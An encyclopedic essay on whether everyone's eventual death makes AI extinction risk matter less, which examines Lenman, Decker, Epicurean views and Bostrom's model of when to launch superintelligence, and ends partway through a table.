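# Natural extinction and ordinary death as baselines for judging existential risk from AI

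## What it means to weigh AI risk against deaths that would happen anyway

People who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction usually compare that outcome with a world without AI in which humanity survives. Some writers think this is the wrong comparison, and question why extinction by AI should be treated as special if everyone would die anyway. The Sun is slowly brightening and will boil off Earth's oceans in about a billion years, according to Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot*. Everyone now alive will have died long before then of age, disease or accident.

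The AI at issue is mostly superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects some recent estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These estimates are personal judgments that rest on different assumptions, but they give an idea of what accepting "a large risk" would mean.

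Existential risk covers any risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord and include futures in which people survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse condition. Under the strict biological definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction. The comparison with natural death suits extinction best, because other existential outcomes, such as permanent AI rule, would not have happened naturally.

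### The argument, premise by premise

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for whom extinction merely reshuffles deaths already due, comes close to stating the argument whole. Written as numbered steps, it runs:

1. Everyone now alive will die, and humanity will come to an end, with or without AI.
2. When a loss is going to occur anyway, it counts for little that it occurs sooner.
3. So the risk that AI will cause human extinction adds little to what people already face.
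4. AI may also prevent some of the deaths that would otherwise occur.
5. So developing AI is acceptable even at a large risk of extinction.

Barring a medical revolution, it is a biological fact that everyone now alive will die. Humanity's eventual extinction is a forecast, though one with considerable support. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) puts the share of all species that have gone extinct at more than 99%. The claim that AI may prevent deaths is also a forecast, both about medicine and about how AI will behave. But the claim that an unavoidable loss counts for little when it comes sooner is a value judgement, and evidence about when people or humanity will die cannot settle it. Arguments that discount AI risk because death and extinction will happen anyway depend on that judgement. Arguing that the risk is worth taking because AI may prevent deaths also requires judging how many prevented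 deaths would make up for a given chance of killing everybody, and who may make that trade.

The claim that AI's extinction risk adds little because everyone dies eventually is hard to accept if taken literally. Doctors only ever postpone deaths, and people value that postponement highly. A milder, more plausible version is that an early loss is bad in proportion to whatever would have filled the time lost. But on that version, AI's extinction risk adds little only if that time is short or would have held little of value, and the fact that everyone dies eventually doesn't establish either.

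Treating earlier death as a small matter is also hard to reconcile with appealing to the deaths that AI may prevent. Preventing a death means delaying it, since people cured of one disease later die of something else. If it matters little that a death comes forty years early, it should matter about as little that a cure delays one by forty years. Anyone who counts the medical benefits at full value has to count the years lost to extinction at full value too. The argument then becomes a comparison of quantities, and its result depends on which quantities are included.

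The argument that extinction would only hasten what was coming anyway relies heavily on a value judgement, which is unusual in the AI debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and find where optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree. Across some 7,500 pairs of opposed arguments, claims about causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if all the others were resolved. Disagreements about values made up 11%. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, disagree about whether anyone can control advanced AI, but both regard extinction as unacceptable, which is the value judgement this argument disputes. Podcast guests may not represent the wider debate, and speakers often leave their values unstated,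 though the method does try to recover unstated premises.

### Three baselines

The word "anyway" implies comparing the risks and benefits of advanced AI with a baseline, which is what would happen without it. Writers conflate three such baselines. The natural end date is the time by which natural causes, such as the Sun's brightening, would end human life on Earth if nobody intervened. The natural extinction rate is the probability per year that natural causes wipe out humanity. Individual mortality is the rate at which people now alive die of age, disease and accident.

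The statement that everyone will die and humanity will end is true in a different sense under each of three baselines. Under the natural end date, humanity will end in about a billion years if it stays on Earth and takes no countermeasures. Under the natural extinction rate, humanity will end eventually, but that could happen next year or in ten million years. Under individual mortality, every living person will die, nearly always within a century, but humanity will continue because other people are born in the meantime. Growiec and Prettner build a model around this difference between individual death and extinction in *The Paradox of Doom*. People who care about their descendants can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but that hedge is worthless against extinction.

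### The arithmetic of a constant hazard

A hazard is the chance per year that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard is a constant *m*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *m*)^*t*, which is very nearly e^(−*mt*) when *m* is small. The expected remaining lifespan is the sum of these chances over all future years, which comes to 1/*m*.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimate that natural extinction risk totals about 1 in 10,000 per century, so *m* is about one in a million per year. If this were the only threat, humanity's expected remaining lifespan would be a million years. Humanity would have a 99.99% chance of surviving the next century (e^(−0.0001)), about a 37% chance of surviving a million years (e^(−1)), and effectively no chance of surviving a billion years (e^(−1000)). Because the hazard is constant, humanity's expected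 remaining lifespan would still be a million years even after it had survived the first million.

Knowing that humanity will eventually go extinct doesn't tell us the risk this year. For any constant yearly risk *m* above zero, the chance of surviving *t* years, e^(−*mt*), shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. A species with a yearly extinction risk of one in a million will therefore die out eventually, as will one with a yearly risk of one in ten, but the first can expect a million more years and the second only ten. Even if the Sun makes survival past the billionth year impossible, the chance of surviving until next Christmas could still be anything from 0 to 100%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes avoiding extinction over a finite period from avoiding it for ever, and estimates of AI risk nearly always concern a finite period.

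Even if every century carries some risk of extinction, the total risk over all future time can stay small if the risk per century falls fast enough, so humanity's end is not mathematically certain. A risk of 1 in 10,000 in the first century that halved every century after that would add up to about 2 in 10,000 in total. Perhaps no such decline is physically possible. But whether humanity ends depends partly on what people do about the threats, and to that extent its end is less certain than the argument requires.

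If AI had, for illustration, a 10% chance of killing everyone at once, the expected loss would be 10% of whatever would otherwise have remained. That remainder depends on the baseline. For individual mortality, the table uses 40 years, the rounded average remaining life expectancy of people now alive from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026).

| Baseline | Sense in which the end comes "anyway" | Expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction now |
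|---|---|---|
| Natural end date | Certain if humanity stays on Earth and does nothing, about a billion years from now | 100 million years of human existence |
| Natural extinction rate | About one chance in a million per year, near-certain only over millions of years | 100,000 years of human existence |
| Individual mortality | Certain for each living person, mostly within a century, while humanity continues | 4 years of life for each living person |

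The end date set by the Sun optimistically assumes that nothing else kills humanity first. It is an odd argument for taking the risk, because the date is so remote that, of the three baselines, it makes early extinction look worst. Only individual mortality makes the loss look modest, and even then the loss is 32 billion years of life, or four years for each of eight billion people.

### Whose years count

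Years of human existence and years in one person's life are different units, and converting between them requires a view about whose lives matter to the decision. A person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, here those already alive. An impersonal view judges outcomes by the value they contain, including the lives of people who might come to exist. Bostrom observes that individual mortality matters a great deal from a person-affecting perspective, whereas existential risk becomes central from an impersonal one.

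By his count, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. A natural extinction risk of one in a million per year, applied to eight billion people, averages 8,000 deaths a year. To someone who cares only about people now alive, natural extinction therefore matters very little compared with ordinary death, and an extinction a billion years from now does not matter at all. Someone who also counts future people would still think ordinary deaths are bad, but those deaths do not stop later generations from being born. An early extinction would prevent those generations from existing, and they could far outnumber everyone now living.

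Neither an impersonal view nor a person-affecting view supports the claim that an earlier loss counts for little. An impersonal view clearly counts against it, at least if future lives would be good. A person-affecting view limits what is at stake to the remaining lifetimes of the living, but people who die at thirty instead of eighty still lose fifty years. On that view, the risk might look worth taking to the living if AI-driven medicine offered them far more years than extinction would take. Bostrom's main figure assumes that people keep for life the death rate of healthy adults in their early twenties, about 0.0007 a year, which gives them an expected 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. The person-affecting case for taking the risk therefore requires that the living have a great deal to gain, which is a much stronger assumption than that they are all going to die.

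### Who uses which baseline

Writers who argue for accepting substantial AI risk rely mostly on the fact that individual people will die anyway. Bostrom makes this argument in a formal model deliberately limited to the interests of existing people, and Decker makes it in an essay, putting the preferences of the living first.

People who cite the natural extinction rate usually do so to argue for caution about AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on how AI research could serve human survival, argues that nature is unlikely to cause human extinction in the next century because it has changed little in 10,000 years and has not caused it in that time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares natural risk directly with AI risk. It estimates that if natural causes were the only other threat, delaying superintelligence by a year would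 lower AI risk by about 1% and raise natural existential risk by only 0.0001%. The AI figure is much less certain than the natural one, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the delay would still lower total risk.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion using welfare economics. In their model, a planner gives less weight to future years, at a yearly discount rate *ρ*. A constant background hazard *m* multiplies the value of year *t* by e^(−*mt*), the chance that humanity survives until then, which is equivalent to raising the discount rate to *ρ* + *m*. With a discount rate of 3% and a natural hazard of one in a million per year, the rate rises to 3.0001%, which barely affects the choice between building and not building advanced AI. The choice could change if AI altered the hazard itself. Growiec and Prettner grant that AI might lower it by designing vaccines, enforcing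 nuclear disarmament or helping people settle other planets, but say it might equally raise it by designing pathogens or making nuclear escalation easier. They think that AI without a guarantee of safety would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to decades, from at least a few hundred thousand years under natural risks alone. Unlike the point about the discount rate, that judgement rests on contested estimates of AI risk.

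The Sun's future comes up mostly in discussions of settling space, not AI risk. Wall (2025), in *Eventually, all life on Earth will be destroyed by the sun*, reports that Elon Musk cites it as a reason to colonise Mars. Centauri Dreams' *StarSearch* (2016) predicts two forced moves, one away from a warming Sun and another, several billion years later, out of the solar system. Both treat the Sun's future as a problem for humanity to solve, which is nearly the opposite of treating it as a reason to worry less about dying early. *should we rage rage against dying mites*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, uses the Sun's remaining six billion years to suggest how far evolution may continue beyond present-day humans.

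Few named writers bring the Sun into the argument over AI risk. Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests, four of whom argued that machines could carry Earth's life to other worlds, since human bodies are fragile and exposed to natural disasters. One speaker came closer to an argument about the Sun, saying that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological catastrophe. AI would let the universe go on doing something interesting, the speaker argued, whereas a lifeless Earth could not produce anything more meaningful in the time it has left. The speaker used the planet's limited future to rank the two catastrophes but still counted both as losses.

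## The view that it does not matter when humanity ends

Anyone who discounts AI risk because everyone will die anyway needs a reason why an unavoidable loss should count for little when it comes sooner. Lenman (2002) offered one for the species as a whole, long before the current debate about AI. *On becoming extinct* argued that from an impersonal standpoint, one that belongs to no particular person or generation, it does not matter when humanity disappears, although particular people may have good reasons to want it to last. This standpoint does not commit Lenman to the impersonal view defined earlier, on which extra good lives make an outcome better, and much of the dispute about his argument is over whether that view is correct.

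### Extinction now or extinction later

In *A good exit*, Handfield develops several of Lenman's points, arguing that the alternative to extinction this century is extinction at some later time, rather than humanity continuing forever, as people naively picture. According to cosmology and thermodynamics, the stars will eventually go out and leave too little energy for living things.

Lenman argues that much of what is bad about extinction falls on the last generation. People commit themselves to causes, institutions and fields of research that need successors, and the last generation will see all of these cut short. But some generation has to be the last, so postponing extinction only passes the misfortune to other people. Lenman therefore concludes, in words Handfield quotes, that "it makes no very obvious difference" when extinction happens.

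Handfield has a simple model of how generations depend on each other, which helps to show what this argument establishes. If there are *n* generations in all, the welfare of generation *i* is

*w*(*i*, *n*) = *p*(*i*) + *s*(*i*, *n*)

where *p* stands for the goods that a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* for the goods it gets from later generations continuing its projects. Suppose, for illustration, that every generation has 10 units of *p* and 5 units of *s*, except the last, which has no successors and gets no *s*. Total welfare over the whole of history is then 15*n* − 5. The missing 5 units are there however large *n* is, which is Lenman's point. But the total also rises by 15 with each extra generation, so the date is irrelevant only if the lives of additional people count for nothing. Pointing out that somebody must be last doesn't show that they count for nothing.

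Lenman rejects the natural objection that humanity would have died young if it ended this century, because he thinks a species has no proper lifespan. Whether the present turns out to be humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how much longer people survive. A person who dies at twenty misses stages of life that people normally go through, but history has no such stages unless one believes that it is heading towards some goal.

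To test whether duration matters in itself, Handfield imagines two human histories. In one, a population the size of New York City's lasts a short time, and in the other, a population the size of the English town of Swindon's lasts much longer. Both histories contain the same number of lives, and each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. That seems right, but the example holds the number of lives fixed, whereas extinction this century would presumably mean far fewer people ever lived.

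Other reasons for wanting humanity to last longer are also weaker than they look, at least if one sets aside the benefit to individuals. One is that art would survive longer. Handfield compares two versions of a meteorite strike that kills everyone. In one of them, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for some years with nobody to see them, but one additional person suffers something like a hard kick in the shins. He doubts that the paintings' survival would justify even that pain. He takes more seriously the idea that a longer history gives humanity more chances to reach some high point of achievement, but this reason would no longer apply if people reached a peak they could not surpass.

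Handfield accepts that extinction need not be a catastrophe, but he still thinks its timing can matter a great deal. To give the case for a longer history its best chance, he assumes that it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it is well enough off, and worse if everyone in it is badly enough off. On those assumptions, a later end is better while good lives remain possible, but an earlier end is better once all future lives would be wretched, as he expects them to be when the universe grows hostile to life.

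### The reasons Lenman still allows

Lenman thinks it perfectly reasonable for people to want successors, and he thinks this wish can be part of a good life. He compares the dismay people would feel at imminent extinction to that of a couple who had planned on children and discover that they cannot have any. In both cases people lose the chance to leave behind something they value. But Lenman thinks it wrong to bring people into existence if one expects them to suffer badly, even if that is the only way to have successors. He does not think the ordinary risks of a human life make it wrong.

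Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, accepts Lenman's impersonal argument and doubts that people need distant successors as much as is often claimed. People can finish most of what they set out to do, such as marrying, travelling or pursuing a career, in their own lifetimes. Trisel quotes the economist Lester Thurow's reply to a speaker who had compared the Earth's 4.5 billion years to one trip around the world by plane. Thurow said he did not care whether humanity stayed on board for another eight feet or for three more circuits. On that scale eight feet is roughly 270 years, so even the earlier ending would come long after Thurow's death.

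Trisel thinks an end within the next few months would be different, and that people would be right to feel distressed because it would cut their own lives short. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* makes a similar distinction between being demoralised because one is living in the last days and being demoralised merely because there will be a last day. Lenman's argument is a good remedy for the second kind of distress. But the extinction that people fear from AI might come within their lifetimes, and then Lenman's local reasons, which concern the generation whose projects would be cut short, apply in full.

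Cholbi thinks Lenman is wrong to confine the badness of extinction to this generation-centred perspective. He argues that people who value only experiences and consequences, and who view the future impersonally, have at least as much reason to hope that humanity outlives them.

### Decker and the Epicurean premise

Lenman's claim is about the species, and his contrast with dying young assumes that an early death can be a tragedy for an individual. Decker extends the indifference to individuals. In his view extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen." He sets future people aside, arguing that the slightest change in when a conception happens produces a different person, so there is no definite group of future people whose wishes one could consult. He also argues that being dead does no harm to people now living, because they stop experiencing when they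 die and nobody is left to mind. He compares death with falling asleep, and asks whether he would notice if he died overnight and somebody with all his memories woke up in the morning.

The idea goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good in themselves for a person, and only painful ones are bad in themselves.
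2. A person's death is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself.
3. Anything else is bad for a person only if it causes her to have something that is bad in itself.
4. Death ends experience, so it causes her to have no bad experiences.
5. Therefore death is not bad for the person who dies.

The conclusion covers only being dead. Dying painfully is still bad, and so is living in fear of it. The weak point is the third step. A general anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, and would be bad for someone if it made her sleep through a joyful occasion. So things can be good or bad for people because of what they prevent. Most philosophers who think death harms people explain the harm this way, by comparing the life a person had with the life she would have had if she had not died when she did. If someone dies at 40 and would otherwise have lived happily to 80,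 they count the harm as the loss of 40 good years, even though she isn't around to notice it.

Decker's overnight case fits this explanation well. A gap in experience does no harm if someone with the same memories wakes up and carries on, because the good years still follow. After extinction, no one would wake up, so no good years would follow.

The same comparison explains when it matters that someone would have died anyway. If a woman dies in an accident on Monday and an undiagnosed illness would have killed her on Friday, the accident deprived her of four days of life. McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, treats such cases as a problem for the deprivation account, which can seem to understate how bad a death is when another cause would soon have killed the person. But these cases give Decker little support, because most people now alive would otherwise die of ordinary causes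 decades from now, and an early extinction would deprive them of those decades.

Epicureans have a better answer than claiming that people cannot lose what they cannot miss. In *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, Voorhoeve (2018) accepts that death harms people when more life would have made their lives better, but argues that an Epicurean sage's life would not be better for being longer. Epicurus thought that pleasure reaches its limit when someone is free from bodily pain and mental distress. The sage reaches this state by wanting only what is easy to secure, and has no strong desire for more years. On Voorhoeve's reading, the sage's life is then complete, and more time in the same pleasant state would not improve it as a whole. This was practical advice in the ancient world, where fewer than half of those born reached 20 and a 20-year-old could expect about 28 more years.

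It does resolve the apparent contradiction in holding both that pleasure is good and that death does no harm. But Voorhoeve grants that death may be bad for people who have not reached the sage's state, and that must include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill. A young child, for example, has hardly had time to complete a life in this sense.

### Whether anyone has an interest in the species

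Thomas Wells defends indifference to human extinction without relying on any claim about individual deaths. In *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, from The Philosopher's Beard, he argues that a species is only a taxonomic grouping of creatures with similar and compatible bodies. It has no mind or plans, so it has no interest in its own survival. He argues that individuals have no interest in the survival of the species as such either. Their children and countries would end if humanity did, but people care about those children and countries rather than the species itself.

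Wells thinks disaster films have confused people by showing extinction only as a process of mass death. He separates the end of the species from the killing by imagining humans evolving over thousands or millions of years into creatures who no longer count as *Homo sapiens*, or uploading themselves to computers. He cannot see why it should matter that no creatures physiologically compatible with us would then be around. One objection is that a universe without humans would contain less valuing. He answers that other living things have interests too, and that if all experience ended, nobody would be left to compare the universe with what it had been.

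*Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, compares two cases that support Wells on the narrow point but suggest a limit to it. In one, an asteroid wipes out humanity in 300 years. In the other, humans disappear by interbreeding with visiting aliens. *Homo sapiens* ends in both, yet the interbreeding seems far preferable, even if the asteroid kills everyone instantly and painlessly. It suggests this is because human projects and culture would continue after the interbreeding but not after the asteroid.

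Wells is probably right that the biological category has no special importance. But showing that nobody has an interest in the category barely weakens the case against AI catastrophe, because people's objections to being killed, or to their children being killed, do not depend on the category. Wells himself acknowledges that extinction would end the things people do care about.

### The equivalence view

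Philosophers who study the ethics of extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The equivalence view holds that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. A further-loss view holds that the absence of people afterwards is also bad. A pro-extinctionist view treats that absence as an improvement, usually because life contains so much suffering; Trisel cites Schopenhauer, who described life as a disturbance of "the blessed calm of nothingness". Most people who hold this view still condemn killing anyone to bring about extinction.

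The equivalence view is easy to confuse with indifference because both hold that the date of the last human death has no importance of its own. Unlike indifference, however, the equivalence view holds that it matters how humanity ends. If everyone freely decided not to have children, the species would die out over 110 to 120 years, the longest that anyone now alive could live. On the equivalence view, this would not be bad, provided that it caused no hardship. If AI killed everyone next year, eight billion people would die prematurely, with whatever pain and terror accompanied their deaths. In the number of people killed, this would be as bad as any catastrophe on Earth could be.

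Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a view of this kind through contractualism, a theory on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. She considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological traumas. She accepts only the last two, and rules out the first because people who are never born cannot reject a principle. So someone who gives no weight to future generations can still have strong reason to oppose building an AI that might kill everybody.

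The fact that people die anyway can also be a reason to look beyond the equivalence view. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference seems to be that others will survive them. Decker starts from the same observation and concludes that extinction is nothing special, but many people conclude that the deaths cannot be all that is terrible about extinction.

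### Killing people who would have died anyway

If a death is excusable because the victim would have died eventually, then any murder seems excusable. Lenman can answer this objection easily, because his claim is only about when the species ends, not when individuals die. Decker has to say more, since he applies the idea to individuals. He bases ethics on what self-interested people would agree to, and they would certainly agree to ban murder, because while alive they fear death and want to avoid it. An Epicurean can add that murder frightens and bereaves the survivors. But if everyone died at once without warning, there would be no survivors and no time for fear. So if we judge only by effects on experience, a sudden, painless extinction would be less objectionable than a single murder, which is hard to believe.

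Decker can also point out that he defends exposing people to a risk of death rather than killing them, and that drivers expose others to such risks every day. Whether that comparison holds depends partly on consent, and even if it holds, any deaths that occur are just as bad.

Trisel describes a girl who has fallen down a well and is in terrible pain. Her father learns that humanity will perish in two weeks and says there is no point in helping her, since everyone will soon be dead. The bystanders would be disgusted and would pull her out. The approaching end gives them less time to do good, but it doesn't make her pain matter less. An Epicurean can accept all of this, because pain is an experience. The case therefore counts against the general claim that nothing matters because we'll all be dead, but not against the Epicurean claim about death itself.

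The claim that extinction merely reshuffles deaths is true of the number of deaths among people now alive, since each of them dies once, with or without AI. But extinction could shorten their lives. At the average of 40 remaining years used earlier, eight billion people killed by AI tomorrow would lose 320 billion years of life in total. A reader commenting on Decker's essay similarly objected that if the welfare of people alive now is the standard, bringing their deaths forward is a very big deal.

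A defender of Lenman has a good reply. If a catastrophe killed everyone 500 years from now, when the population was again eight billion with the same mix of ages, it would also destroy 320 billion years of life. Postponing a sudden extinction doesn't reduce this loss, so from a standpoint that favours no generation, it again seems to make no difference which generation bears it.

But a later end need not be sudden. People who saw it coming far enough ahead could stop having children, and then nobody would have to die early. Handfield also points out that postponing extinction makes the present generation better off without making the eventual last generation worse off, since those people would not otherwise have existed. In the example, they would also have had their lives up to the catastrophe, and everyone born in the intervening 500 years would have had theirs. One can refuse to count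 those lives as a gain, but the reason must come from a theory about the value of future people, not from the certainty of extinction.

### Nothing will matter in a million years

Wells opens his essay by arguing more broadly that humanity's end shouldn't matter to people now because it won't matter from the perspective of the universe. Nagel (1971) gives a well-known reply to this kind of reasoning in *The Absurd*. If nothing people do now will matter in a million years, then equally, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now. That includes the fact that what people do now won't matter then, so this fact gives nobody a reason to care less about what happens in the meantime.

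The reply works because it treats distance in time the same way in both directions. Someone could escape it by claiming that the far future is the right standpoint for judging the present but not the reverse, though it is hard to see why that would be so. Trisel suggests that the thought is still tempting because people who despair that their works will eventually perish have often raised their standard without noticing. Tolstoy, for example, once judged his efforts by whether he was making progress, and later dismissed the same efforts because they would be forgotten.

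Nagel's point shows that even if extinction will seem insignificant in a million years, this is no evidence that it doesn't matter. It does not show that extinction does matter. Defenders of indifference can therefore drop the cosmic perspective without weakening their case much. Wells can still argue that nobody has an interest in the species, and Lenman compares an earlier end with a later one without asking how either will look in a million years.

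### Whether Decker can value longer lives

Decker thinks people alive now would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, and he gives this as a reason to develop AI. But someone who regards death as no loss may not be able to count escaping it as a gain. On Voorhoeve's interpretation of Epicurus, extra time adds nothing to a complete life, so the sage loses nothing by dying early and would gain nothing from a cure for ageing. AI might still be worth having if it relieved pain.

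Decker also remarks that if death is itself a negative, then when deaths occur "is not that big a deal". That would be true if every death were equally bad whenever it happened and nothing else mattered. But then even the 1,400-year lifespans in Bostrom's main figure would be no improvement, because each person would still die eventually, and only abolishing death altogether would help. Such a view would also count in favour of extinction, since it would prevent the deaths of people who would otherwise have been born.

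Decker probably holds neither of these positions. He regards people not existing as "a zero, not a negative number". If being dead counts as zero and a good year of life as more than zero, he can consistently value longer lives without thinking that death is bad in itself. McMahan thinks Epicurus's reasoning also allows continued life to be good even if death is not bad, though he finds this counterintuitive. Decker's appeal to the preferences of the living is also consistent with this position, since people want more years while they are alive.

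This is his best answer, but it means giving up the claim that extinction only changes when people die, since the years extinction would take then count as much as the years AI might add. He can still argue that a chance of many more centuries of life justifies risking people's remaining decades, but he would need to show that the odds are good enough.

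## The view that AI is a risky operation for people who are already dying

Whether it is worth risking people's remaining decades for a chance of many more centuries of life depends on the odds. Bostrom tried to calculate them in his February 2026 working paper, the source of the earlier figures of 40 and 1,400 years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom still believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he argues that, for people now alive, even a large chance of that may be worth accepting.

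### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. The operation carries a much higher risk of dying that day, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many more years in better health. Several critics have instead compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks AI is different because a person who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, and one who plays and survives gains nothing.

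The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality, about 170,000 deaths a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. Both statements could be true, but only the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares expect would also prevent later generations from being born.

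The comparison with a dying patient can hold even for a healthy thirty-year-old, because the calculation depends on the ratio between the years at risk and the years on offer. Risking 40 years for 1,400 is the same ratio as risking six months for seventeen and a half years, and many patients would accept a dangerous operation for that. The comparison fits less well in other ways. Human extinction would also kill the patient's children and friends, who would survive a failed operation. Patients also normally decide for themselves whether to have surgery, whereas hardly anyone has a say in whether a company launches an AI.

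### Whether to launch at all

Bostrom's first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Suppose that a launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise gives people 1,400 more years on average. Expected remaining life is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years with a launch and 40 years without one. Launching gives people more expected life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

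Both lifespans are rough estimates. Bostrom gets 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He gets 1,400 by assuming that everyone keeps the death rate of healthy young adults, about 0.07% a year. In developed countries that rate ranges from 0.05% to 0.08%, which would give a lifespan between 1,250 and 2,000 years, but the highest acceptable risk would only vary between 96.8% and 98%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because most deaths among young adults have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those.

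The general version uses death rates and allows for life becoming better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, so that average remaining life is 1/*m*₀ or 1/*m*₁. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Life without superintelligence is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and a launch is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching comes out ahead if

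*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good as now, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%, and if it were ten times as good, to 99.7%. Quality makes little difference because the extra length has already pushed the limit close to 100%. It would matter far more if superintelligence added only 20 years, since the limit at equal quality would then be about 33%.

At a risk just under the limit, a 96% chance that everybody dies at once, expected remaining life is 56 years, which is more than 40. The average is that high only because the survivors in the other 4% of cases live so long. Someone who cares about getting a reasonable share of a normal life, and not just about the average, could accept this arithmetic and still refuse the gamble.

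Bostrom also notes that the catastrophe probability could stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One reader objected that the model would then justify a launch that is certain to kill nearly 97% of people, as long as the rest get 1,400 years each. Most people would find that monstrous. Yet a model that only adds up life-years values this launch and the gamble with everyone's lives equally, because the expected total is the same. The two cases do differ morally, since in the gamble each person has the same chance of benefiting. But anyone who rejects the certain killing has accepted that more than the total matters, and may then want to reconsider the gamble.

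The model also treats immediate death as the worst outcome. Bostrom points out that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, might leave many people alive, and concludes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%, plausibly even 100%. That conclusion depends on what the survivors' lives would be like. If a failed launch left people in a condition as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the same calculation would put the limit at 1,360/2,800, or about 49%. Several commenters on the paper raised outcomes of this kind, such as permanent servitude. Bostrom's limit holds only if such outcomes are very unlikely compared with extinction.

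### When to launch

People who want to slow AI down mostly do not want to give it up for ever, and the patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore turns to the question of how long to wait if safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time. Besides the two death rates, his model needs these quantities:

- *t* is the number of years until launch.
- *p*₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today.
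- *g* is the fraction by which safety work reduces that probability each year.
- *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) is the same rate of progress expressed continuously, so the catastrophe probability at time *t* is *p*₀e^(−*rt*).

The expected remaining life of someone alive today is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the years the person can then expect to live.

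To find the best date, consider delaying slightly when the catastrophe probability stands at *p*. Per year of delay, the risk falls by *rp*, which is worth *rp*/*m*₁ years of life, and people also get the year itself. Against that, a fraction *m*₀ of them die before the launch, and each loses an expected (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years. The gain and the loss are equal when

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

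So people should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch when it gets there. Setting *p*₀e^(−*rt*) equal to the threshold and solving for *t* gives the best launch time:

*t*∗ = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already at or below the threshold, so the best choice under the model is to launch immediately.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, then *r* = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105, *m*₀ = 1/40 = 0.025 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007, so the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. If the risk today is 20%, just above the threshold, the best wait is about eight months. If it is 50%, the best wait is about 9.4 years, and the launch still carries a 19% risk of killing everyone.

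In the model, about 21% of people die during the longer wait of 9.4 years before launch. But the launch becomes so much safer in that time that the chance of reaching the long life rises from 50% to 64%, and expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

The table gives the threshold and the best wait for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
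|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | 69% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
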